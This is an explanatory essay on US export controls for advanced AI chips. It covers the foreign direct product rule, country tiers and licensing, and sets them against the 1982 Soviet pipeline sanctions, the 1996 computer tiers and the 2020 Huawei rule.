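# Country-tiered chip export rules and the foreign direct product rule: American export law beyond American borders

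## How American export law reaches chips made and sold abroad

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain buyers. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, from Chinese buyers.

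Many of the chips that the United States seeks to control never pass through the country. A Taiwanese company makes them, largely with South Korean memory, for data centres all over the world. American officials have therefore come to rely on two legal tools. The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to a foreign-made item because it was made using American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Country tiers give different groups of countries different access to the same chip. Both tools raise the old question in trade law of whether a law that applies abroad can substitute for the participation of allied and third countries.

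### How a one-country control leaks

If the United States forbids its own firms to sell a Chinese factory the machines that etch circuits into silicon, the factory can buy similar machines from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company. The American firm loses a sale and the factory loses some time. The direct product rule mainly addresses this kind of substitution, since it can put the Japanese machines under American law as well. If the ban covers only sales to China, a trading company in a third country can also buy the American machines legally and send them on. Export lawyers call this diversion, and country tiers mainly address it.

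How well an export control works depends partly on how easily buyers can replace the product. Finished AI chips are hard to replace. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that Chinese output of AI chips would be 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, did not plan to match NVIDIA's H200 chip before the last quarter of 2027. Buyers have more alternatives further up the supply chain, because no single country controls every step.

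| Step | Leading firms and where they are |
|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA and AMD (United States) |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States); Siemens EDA (German-owned, run from the United States) |
| Manufacturing equipment | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines; Tokyo Electron (Japan); Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States) |
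| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) well behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), with many further plants in Malaysia and elsewhere in Asia |

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, shows how these steps combine in one product. NVIDIA designs it in California, TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, and the finished package joins that processor to five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. American companies are strong in the steps at the top of the table and weak in those in the middle, where the chip itself is made. A law that covered only American goods would therefore miss much of this production. But almost every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or software, and the direct product rule makes that dependence a basis for American jurisdiction.

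### Four ways an item comes under the EAR

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text of April 2026, sets out when an item is "subject to the EAR". The term covers everything inside the United States, including goods passing through from one foreign country to another. American-made items are also covered, wherever they are. A firm in Singapore that resells one to Thailand is therefore making a "reexport", a shipment between two foreign countries that may need an American licence.

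The remaining two grounds cover goods made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR when controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. That share is 25% for most destinations and 10% for Groups E:1 and E:2, a few countries under the harshest American restrictions, including Iran and North Korea. For example, a foreign-made server might sell for $100,000 and contain $20,000 of controlled American parts. Under this rule, the EAR would cover a shipment of that server to Iran, but not to most other countries. For some sensitive goods the threshold is zero, so any controlled American content brings the product under the EAR.

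The de minimis rule is based on the American content in a product. A machine that etches a chip does not become part of it, so a chip from a factory full of American machines may have no American content. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap because it is based on the technology, software and equipment used to make the product. It has two branches. The first covers an item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as a chip laid out with an American design program. The second covers an item made in a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or in a plant with a "major component" that is one. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

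The second branch can apply even when the chipmaking machine is not American. ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei*, a law firm's alert on the May 2020 amendment, gives the example of a Taiwanese factory that uses a Chinese machine for one essential step. If the machine's maker relied on a listed type of American technology, the Taiwanese chips can fall under American law. Teter's *Out of Control* (2026), a critical comment in a law journal, calls this a "contamination" principle and concludes that the input test does little to limit the rule.

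Every version of the rule limits its reach through a product scope, which specifies the American input and usually the foreign output, and a destination or end-user scope. A rule applies only to items that fall within both. BIS now has several of these rules, and they are easiest to compare side by side.

| Version | American input | Foreign product | Destination or end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security | Technology or software sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the recipient | Only items under national-security controls | Country Groups D:1, E:1 and E:2 |
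| Entity List, footnote 1 | A long list of electronics, computing and telecoms technology and software | Any item | Any transaction in which a footnote 1 company, such as Huawei, takes part, and parts for its products |
| Advanced computing | Much the same list | AI chips above set performance levels, and computers that contain them | Anywhere in the world |

The National Security version is the original. The law firm Akin Gump dates it to May 1959 and its recent form to April 1996; BIS added versions for military items in 2013 and for satellites in 2014. The original rule stayed narrow for six decades. Wiley's *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions* (2020) notes that both the American input and the foreign product had to be under national-security controls, which apply to a fairly small set of goods. BIS's *Foreign Direct Products of U.S. Technology* (2010) restated another limit: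 the input had to be technology or software that required a written assurance, in which the foreign firm receiving the technology promises where it and its products may go. The old rule therefore largely bound companies that had already agreed to it. The 2020 amendments, aimed at Huawei, dropped the written-assurance requirement and the national-security limit on products.

### One chip from Taiwan to Malaysia

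A British company designs an AI chip, which TSMC makes in Taiwan using Dutch, Japanese and American machines. The British company sells a thousand of the chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre, and no American firm is a party to the sale. Does American export law apply?

The chips are not of American origin, and if they fly straight from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur, they never enter the United States. If they also contain no controlled American parts, the de minimis rule does not cover them, and only the advanced computing version of the direct product rule could apply. The chips easily meet that rule's input test because the factory cannot make them without American deposition and inspection machines.

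The output test turns on computing power. The EAR measure this as total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If the British chip is as fast as an H100, it can do about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. At 8 bits it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same.

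A chip falls into entry 3A090.a, the top class of the control list, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density criterion stops designers from avoiding the 4,800 threshold by using many small, dense chips. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. (IFP puts it at almost ten times the threshold, which fits the 1,600 figure.) The British chip therefore meets the output test. It also meets the destination test, because this version of the rule applies worldwide, so it is subject to the EAR.

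Even then, the seller may not need a licence, because the direct product rules settle only whether an item is within American jurisdiction. BIS moved them into the part of the regulations on scope for this reason, as its notice in the Federal Register (2022) explains. Other provisions determine whether the shipment needs a licence, and for Malaysia the answer has changed. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 put a worldwide licence requirement on such chips, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then imposed a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, with effect from 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the same rule removed most of the AI diffusion rule but kept the worldwide scope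 of the direct product test.

As of early December 2026, the seller must apply to BIS for permission to send a British-designed, Taiwanese-made chip to a Malaysian buyer. If the buyer were the Malaysian subsidiary of an American company, a report to BIS would normally be enough.

American export law makes TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, the first to check whether a chip is controlled, and TSMC cannot rely on a customer's word that the chip is weak. Under the 2025 text, a factory that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. It can rebut the presumption with performance figures from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or by showing, through its own count or that of an approved packaging company, that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers.

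### Licences, country groups and the Entity List

A licence permits a particular transaction, and BIS can attach conditions to it. An applicant for an advanced-chip licence must submit a purchase order and state the shipment's total TPP, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. For the thousand British chips, the total is about 15.8 million. BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the quantity on the order. Conditions can cover much more than the buyer's identity. In January 2026, BIS published terms in the Federal Register for sales of certain advanced chips to China. One term caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers.

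The regulations also set how BIS officials review licence applications. Officials review some transactions case by case and start from a presumption of approval or denial for others, so a licence requirement can mean paperwork in one country and a near-ban in another. A licence *exception* is a standing permission that a seller can use without applying if the transaction meets its terms. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covers chips moving through the production chain and remained in force after the November 2026 rule.

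The reach of these rules depends largely on country groups. Groups A:1, A:5 and A:6 consist mostly of close partners. The D groups cover countries that raise particular concerns, such as national security (D:1) or missile technology (D:4), and a country can be in several at once. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS can combine groups to set different licence requirements for each product. In the February 2025 text, the strongest chips needed a licence everywhere. The next class down needed one in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, and high-bandwidth memory needed one only in D:5 and Macau. BIS had long sorted countries this way, and the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule made the sorting more explicit.

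The Entity List targets named foreign companies, institutes and individuals instead of countries. They may receive specified items only under licence, wherever they are. A footnote beside a name means that a special direct product rule applies. Teter counts more than 150 footnoted entities tied to Huawei, nearly 100 with alleged links to China's AI sector, and over a dozen chip factories. He objects that the Huawei version of the rule has no output test, so it can apply to an old laptop or a games console as readily as to a military component.

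Many of these rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the destination or the end user. Under the EAR, this includes being aware that a particular destination or end user is highly probable, so a distributor who avoids asking where the chips are going may still have knowledge.

### What a foreign firm has to lose

BIS can fine a Taiwanese packaging company that has no American shareholders, staff, bank account or other assets, but the agency has little means of collecting the fine.

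In April 2023 BIS imposed the largest known fine under the direct product rule, $300 million, on Seagate, a disk-drive maker with large operations in California, and its Singapore affiliate. According to *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)*, a blog post by ishanvnagpal, Seagate had shipped 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, to Huawei. Such drives normally need no licence, but these came under the EAR because Seagate used American-derived equipment to make them, in steps such as coating surfaces and finding small defects. WireScreen, a seller of supply-chain data, quotes BIS as calling the fine its "largest standalone administrative penalty". The case shows that BIS will enforce the rule on foreign-made goods, but it is weak evidence that BIS could enforce it against a company it cannot reach through American assets.

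The main threat to such a company is being cut off from items subject to the EAR. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars the company from dealing in those items and bars everyone else from supplying them to it. BIS's regulations expressly apply these orders to foreign persons. BIS can also put the company on the Entity List. Either way, KLA would have to stop sending spare parts and Synopsys would have to stop renewing software licences. American chip designers could no longer send the technical files for their products, which are also subject to the EAR. A packaging company could be in serious trouble within months, even if no American court ever heard a case against it.

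This gives the law force abroad, but only to the extent that the foreign firm depends on American suppliers and customers. ArentFox Schiff raised the objection in 2020 that a manufacturer could replace its American machines where they have foreign competitors. Cost and time are the main deterrents for makers of the most advanced chips, because a factory that replaces its inspection or deposition tools has to retune its whole process. For older chips the switch is easier. The threat is therefore strongest against makers of the most advanced chips, which suits Washington, but it weakens each time a foreign rival catches up with an American tool.

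BIS also has difficulty detecting violations abroad, because it has no police powers in Taiwan or Malaysia. It can read shipping records and question American suppliers, but to inspect a warehouse in Johor it needs the Malaysian government's consent and usually its help.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not do the job

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, is a forum in which 42 member states agree on export controls. They maintain a common list of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member then writes into its own law. After the members' December 2015 meeting, for example, BIS amended the American control list to match, in a rule available on vLex, a legal database.

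The old direct product rule relied on this system. Akin Gump notes that the items under American national-security controls are largely those on the Wassenaar list. So before 2020, the United States mostly claimed authority over foreign goods that other governments had already agreed were dangerous.

The forum was poorly suited to controlling advanced AI chips. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can keep an item off the list. Its founding document rules out measures directed against a particular state, which makes it hard to use for a policy about China. China, Malaysia and Taiwan, where the chips are made, are not members. Even when members agree to list an item, each decides for itself whether to license a given sale. BIS instead put the AI chip entry on its own list under "regional stability", a heading that doesn't require other countries' agreement,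 but this left other governments with no duty to follow.

### Four kinds of conduct by a foreign government

A foreign government's response can be placed on a scale of four steps. The lowest is obstruction, where the government forbids its companies to obey the American rule or orders them to deliver the goods anyway. The second is toleration, where companies comply with American law for their own reasons and the government lets them. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November 2026 that the country's data-centre operators should comply with the new American restrictions. His advice is friendly to the American rule but still counts as toleration, because it does not make breaking the rule an offence in Malaysia.

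Only the last two of the four steps amount to allied participation. In the third, matching law, the government writes a control into its own statutes and can enforce it in its own courts. In the fourth, joint enforcement, its customs officers and prosecutors share information with their American counterparts and act on it.

American law treats the second step and the third differently. BIS sets no de minimis threshold for one class of lithography machines when they will be used to make advanced chips, so a single controlled American part can bring a foreign machine under the EAR. But BIS waives this rule if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. A government can be on different steps for different goods. For example, it may control its own chipmaking machines but only tolerate the American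 rules on finished chips.

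## Two precedents: the Soviet gas pipeline and the computer tiers

The United States used both tools well before AI chips existed. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan's administration applied American export law to European companies that were making equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, but it backed down within five months. In January 1996 President Bill Clinton's administration sorted all countries into four tiers for exports of powerful computers. The tiers lasted longer, but by 2002 they restricted very little.

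### A French licence for an American rotor

The pipeline was to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Congressional Research Service (1982) estimated that it would carry an extra 40 billion cubic metres a year, enough to triple Soviet gas exports to the region. European and Japanese companies were to supply pipe and machinery, with credit from Western banks. Reagan's officials argued that the line would expose Western Europe to Soviet threats to cut off the gas and would earn Moscow hard currency. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all wanted the equipment orders, and all but Britain also wanted the gas.

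In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and Reagan responded by banning American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from shipping rotors, the spinning cores of the pipeline's gas turbines, to turbine builders in Britain, West Germany and Italy. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a General Electric licence to make the same rotors and could supply them instead. In 1982 the administration tried to prevent this by extending American law to the foreign supplier. BIS faces the same problem today with chipmaking machines, because foreign suppliers can replace American ones.

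Washington could also have asked its allies to join the ban through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), the Cold War group in which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan controlled trade with the Soviet bloc. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), CoCom operated from 1949 until 1994. Its members met regularly in Paris, kept a common list of goods and could block one another's exports. Pipeline turbines were not on the list, and the European members did not want to add them. With the June 1982 rule, the United States therefore tried to impose by law a control its allies would not agree to.

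### What the June 1982 rule covered

The European Community, which opposed the rule, gave the fullest account of it in *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R*, published in August 1982. Companies in third countries needed American permission to reexport American-made oil and gas machinery to the Soviet Union. Any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" also needed permission to sell oil and gas machinery to the Soviet Union from outside the United States. The rule defined that phrase to include foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, so a French subsidiary of a Texan company was covered even if it used only French parts and designs.

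The rule also covered foreign companies with no American owner if their products derived directly from American technical data and one of three conditions held: the company had given a written assurance when it received the data, it had agreed by contract to follow American export rules, or an American person had licensed the data or was earning royalties on it. The royalty condition applied no matter when the data had left the United States, so a licence that a company had signed years earlier could bring it under the ban.

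### How the allies answered

The British government forbade four companies to comply with the rule, using a 1980 statute designed to counter foreign trade measures. The French government requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, and ordered it to deliver the compressors it had built. West Germany and Italy issued no such orders, but both governments said their companies should honour their contracts. Italy's main contractor, Nuovo Pignone, was state-owned.

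The companies shipped. On 26 August the Commerce Department issued denial orders against Dresser France and its French partner Creusot-Loire, cutting them off from American goods and technology. By early October it had done the same to Nuovo Pignone, John Brown in Scotland and AEG-Kanis in West Germany. But it had meanwhile narrowed the orders to oil and gas goods, which made them much weaker, since the companies could still buy American computers or machine tools. Dresser Industries asked a federal court in Washington to protect its subsidiary, but the judge refused, so Dresser France remained under American penalties for a delivery the French government had ordered.

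Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French company for use in the Soviet Union. When Sensor said that the American rule prevented delivery, the buyer sued in the Netherlands. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the district court in The Hague ruled on 17 September that international law did not give the American president authority over such a company, and ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a daily penalty. Sensor was Dutch because it was incorporated under Dutch law. The court saw no direct effect of the sale inside the United States, and it did not accept that an American foreign-policy aim was enough to override a Dutch contract.

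The case matters for chips because the Dutch government did not have to act. Even when a foreign government tolerates an American rule, its courts may order a local company to break it if a customer sues.

### Territory, nationality and effects

Under international law, a state can normally make rules for what happens on its territory and for what its nationals do anywhere. The European Community argued that the June rule had neither basis. The manufacturing and sales took place in Europe. The International Court of Justice had said in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970 that a company's nationality traditionally depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office. American shareholders therefore did not make Dresser France an American company.

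The remaining companies were linked to the United States only by a licence or a purchase. The Community argued that American authority over them made sense only if technology stayed American wherever it went. Its lawyers said that "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", and cited decisions from Hong Kong in 1953 and Antwerp in 1966 to show that American jurisdiction does not follow American goods once they have landed in another country.

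The Community also considered two grounds that were more contested. The *protective principle* lets a state punish acts abroad that threaten its security, if states with developed legal systems generally treat those acts as crimes. The Community thought this ground was unavailable because the Commerce Department had issued the rule under the foreign-policy section of its statute, not the national-security section. The *effects doctrine* lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects at home. The Community's lawyers could not see what direct effect a British turbine on a Siberian pipeline would have in the United States.

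They also pointed out that Congress had made it illegal for American companies to join certain foreign boycotts, because it did not want other states to use those companies for their own foreign policy. They wrote that the June rule used European companies for American foreign policy, and did so more directly than the boycotts used American ones.

The United States replied with two arguments, ownership and consent. If a government could regulate a parent company but not its subsidiaries, the parent could route a forbidden sale through one of them. Many licensees had also promised in writing to obey American export rules. The Community answered that a private contract cannot enlarge a state's jurisdiction, and that a government that encourages such clauses is misusing freedom of contract. Consent seems a fair argument against a company that signed, but it does not bind that company's government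 or justify the royalty condition, which covered companies that had promised nothing.

American legal opinion has since become more open to arguments from both sides. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of foreign relations law, an influential summary by scholars and judges, accepted in 1987 that a state might regulate foreign subsidiaries in exceptional cases where a major national interest required it. The test in the 2018 edition is whether there is a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Under that test, it is an open question whether an American inspection tool in a Taiwanese factory connects the United States to every chip made there. Teter's 2026 complaint that American inputs "contaminate" foreign goods resembles what the Europeans said about nationality.

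Today's direct product rules are harder to defend than the 1982 rule in one respect, because BIS dropped the written-assurance requirement for the Huawei rule in 2020 and can no longer say that the foreign manufacturer agreed in advance. They are easier to defend in that BIS justifies the chip controls by the danger of Chinese military use, so it can at least invoke the protective principle. That principle still fits poorly, because few states treat selling a chip to a data centre as a crime.

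### What Washington received, and what the case predicts

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced that the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other sources of energy, to strengthen CoCom's controls, and to work towards a common policy on export credits. The French government said at once that it was not a party to any such agreement. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline in 1983, and its gas reached France at the start of 1984.

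The allies' promises did not make up for the damage. Some of them concerned controls that the allies would operate themselves. Washington might have obtained those without the June rule, although the dispute may have made the Europeans more willing to offer them. At home, the head of the United States Chamber of Commerce attacked the controls in July 1982 as unilateral, extraterritorial and retroactive, according to a later Congressional Research Service paper (1982). In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to break existing contracts for reasons of foreign policy.

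If chips followed the same course, allied governments would order their companies to deliver, BIS would blacklist a few of those companies, and the president would then settle for promises of joint controls. The main reason to doubt this is that an advanced chip factory needs constant support from American suppliers, so a denial order would hurt it much sooner than it would a turbine builder like Alsthom, which already had the drawings and could make rotors without further help.

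The two targets also differ in how much they need the restricted technology. The Congressional Research Service judged that a lack of Western technology would not stop the Soviet Union from building new lines, and the European Community pointed out that existing Soviet pipelines had enough spare capacity for the first deliveries. European governments could therefore argue that they were being asked to lose money without stopping the project. That argument is weaker for AI chips, because Chinese production is still a small fraction of American production, but it becomes stronger for any product that Chinese companies learn to make.

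Europeans objected that the pipeline sanctions required their manufacturers to give up Soviet orders while American farmers kept theirs, since Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981. An ally that loses sales of chipmaking equipment can make a similar complaint about the terms BIS published in January 2026 for selling advanced American chips to China.

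### Four tiers for computers

The United States had long restricted exports of powerful computers, which can help design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battles. Regulators measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of today's TPP. The threshold above which a computer needed an export licence was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994.

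The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) replaced this single line with four country tiers from 22 January 1996. (The bureau took its present name, BIS, in 2002.)

| Tier | Countries | When a buyer needed a licence in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Turkey | Never |
| 2 | Most of Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa; South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia; Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic | Above 10,000 MTOPS; officials generally approved |
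| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Israel, Russia and the rest of the former Soviet Union, most of the Middle East and North Africa | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; above 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programmes |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | For almost any computer; officials generally refused |

The sorting was imprecise in places. Israel was in the same tier as China, and Laos was listed in both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

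*Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists six criteria that officials used to assign countries to tiers: a country's weapons programmes, its membership of non-proliferation and export-control groups, the quality of its export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history. A government could therefore earn a better tier by running good export controls.

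The Bureau of Export Administration went further for Japan. A company could reexport a powerful American computer from Japan to a Tier 2 or Tier 3 country without separate American permission if Japan had authorised the shipment. The United States could allow this because the two governments had coordinated their supercomputer exports since 1984. Japan was sometimes stricter than the United States. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that when the United States raised the limit in the two countries' agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

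### Five increases in thirty months

The limits stayed the same for three and a half years and then rose quickly. The first date below is when the tiers took effect, and the rest are the dates of the president's announcements. All figures are in MTOPS.

| Date | Tier 2 limit | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 30,000 or 33,000 (accounts differ) | 20,000 |
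| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None; Tier 2 joined Tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold between July 1999 and January 2002, doubling about every six months. The limit for military buyers rose from 2,000 to 6,500 in 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) then abolished the distinction between civilian and military buyers.

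The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) also promoted Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to Tier 1, and Lithuania, Latvia and Bulgaria followed between 2001 and 2006.

Officials based the limits mainly on what computer companies were about to sell. In August 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor machine that manufacturers expected to be widely available early the next year. The law also required the president to report on every military use of computers up to the new level. GAO found that the president's report included 22 of the 172 such uses that a government study had identified.

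Ordinary computers were improving fast. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 most new desktop machines ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office computers would have exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China.

### Foreign rivals, resale and linked machines

The Clinton administration justified the 1996 reform by citing foreign availability, the idea that a control is pointless if buyers can get the same product elsewhere. It relied on a Stanford University study that concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence to support that conclusion.

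GAO's companion report on the market, *Export Controls* (1998), found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, but two of these reported no sales to Tier 3. A German company had made a few sales there. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls much like the American ones, and American manufacturers could not name any sale in Tier 3 that they had lost to a foreign competitor. GAO concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not freely available to Tier 3 buyers from foreign sources. Allied participation had kept the control working, at least for new machines from allied factories.

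Foreign officials told GAO, however, that they did not enforce American reexport rules on American computers that had arrived without a licence. Since Tier 1 buyers never needed a licence, a computer could go to Germany with no American paperwork, and no German official would check where it went next. GAO could not establish whether improper reexports from Tier 1 had occurred.

There were known diversions elsewhere. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million over 17 computers that had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson also describe a Sun Microsystems computer that turned up at a Chinese military research institute in 1997. A distributor in Hong Kong, which was in Tier 2, had allegedly sold it without a licence. American officials had trouble finding such cases because China allowed no inspections until 1998. Even a successful inspection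 established only where a machine was, not how its owners used it.

*Clustering*, or linking many small computers to work on one problem, weakened the controls more than smuggling did. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, and GAO called the controls "ineffective" in December 2000 for this reason. It printed a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, added that clusters were easier to build than to run, so a large single machine still had some value to a foreign buyer.

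GAO also objected to MTOPS as a measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out memory speed and the connections inside the machine. The TPP formula has the same weakness because it counts only arithmetic.

### How the tiers faded

GAO wanted a panel of experts to find a better control, but the administration took clustering as a reason to loosen the existing one. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) tripled the Tier 3 limit to 85,000 MTOPS, citing the computing power that buyers could get by linking personal computers. It also abolished Tier 2 on the ground that its members posed no proliferation or security threat. Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the computer controls altogether, but a 1997 statute prevented this.

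In a rule in the Federal Register (2002), President George W. Bush's administration raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, about the power of a common 32-processor server. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a new measure that the Wassenaar members had agreed on. No government ever formally ended the tier system. The Bureau of Industry and Security still listed Computer Tiers 1 and 3 in its regulations in November 2025, although no computers still qualified for the Tier 3 exception. In August 2026, the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still required a security plan from anyone applying to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country.

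This history suggests that chip sellers will press for higher limits as their products improve and that officials will tend to follow the market. It also suggests that a middle tier is hard to keep. Its members are mostly friendly countries that resent their place in it, and officials approve most of their applications, so the licences come to look like paperwork. But a middle tier also contains the trading hubs through which goods are diverted. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which had three tiers, put many of the same countries in its middle tier.

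Clustering is an even more obvious problem now, because developers routinely train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, and a limit on each chip does not limit the cluster. But in 2000 a Chinese or Indian engineer could build a cluster from personal computers, which factories in many countries made by the million. Matching a large group of controlled AI chips today takes a great many weaker AI chips, along with the memory, networking and electricity to run them, and only a few companies make such chips in quantity. The comparison with 2000 therefore holds only to the extent that Chinese factories can produce those weaker chips in large numbers or the United States allows other companies to sell them.

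## Huawei and the direct product rule of 2020

Huawei, a Chinese company, sells phones and mobile network equipment. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips but has no factory. In 2019 TSMC made HiSilicon's best processors, and only Samsung could have offered anything comparable. In May 2020 BIS rewrote the direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders the same day, although no Taiwanese law required it to.

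### The 2019 listing and the chips it missed

On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). American prosecutors had charged Huawei with breaking American law, including the sanctions on Iran, and with obstructing their investigation. BIS added 46 more affiliates that August. Anyone sending these companies an item subject to the EAR now needed a licence, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

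Google cut ties with Huawei within days, but TSMC kept making chips for it. TSMC's spokesperson, Elizabeth Sun, told reporters that American software and technology made up less than 25% of its products, as the Taipei Times (2019) reported. TSMC had made its own assessment and taken advice from an American lawyer. Business Standard's *TSMC to continue making chips for Huawei*, citing a Japanese newspaper, reports that in calculating that share the company counted American intellectual property and materials, but not the American machines in its factories.

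That was a reasonable reading of the de minimis rule, which measures what is in a product. The direct product rule at the time applied based on how a product was made, but it covered only goods under national-security controls, which did not include ordinary phone processors. The listing therefore cut Huawei off from American suppliers but did not stop its main chip supplier from selling to it.

American restrictions still hurt Huawei. Fortune (2020) reported a $12 billion shortfall in the company's 2019 revenue and a 35% fall in its overseas phone sales in early 2020. The pandemic probably explains some of the fall in phone sales, but phones without Google's apps would have been hard to sell in Europe anyway.

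### What the May 2020 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) took effect on 15 May 2020, before the public could comment on the rule. It added a footnote 1 to the Entity List and applied it to Huawei and 114 affiliates. The footnote brought two kinds of foreign-made item under American law.

One category was anything that Huawei itself produced or developed using certain American technology or software, and BIS gave a chip design as an example. If HiSilicon's engineers laid out a processor in Shenzhen with American design software, the design was subject to the EAR.

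The other was anything that a foreign factory made from a design by Huawei or a listed affiliate, if the factory used equipment derived from listed American technology or software. This provision was aimed at TSMC. It applied whether or not the design was itself subject to the EAR, so HiSilicon could not have escaped it by switching to Chinese design software.

The rule listed the American inputs that triggered it under sixteen classification numbers. The first digit of each number gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecoms and information security) and the letter gives the type (D for software, E for technology). Eight of the sixteen, such as 3E001, cover relatively sensitive software and technology. The other eight, such as 3E991 and 3D991, cover items so ordinary that exporters can send them to most countries without a licence. Including these ordinary items made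 the rule very hard to avoid, because a chip factory could hardly operate without them, even if it might do without the most sensitive American technology.

The equipment test was also easy to meet, because a single "major component" derived from the listed American technology was enough. That component could be a foreign-made testing machine, and the rule set no minimum share of value.

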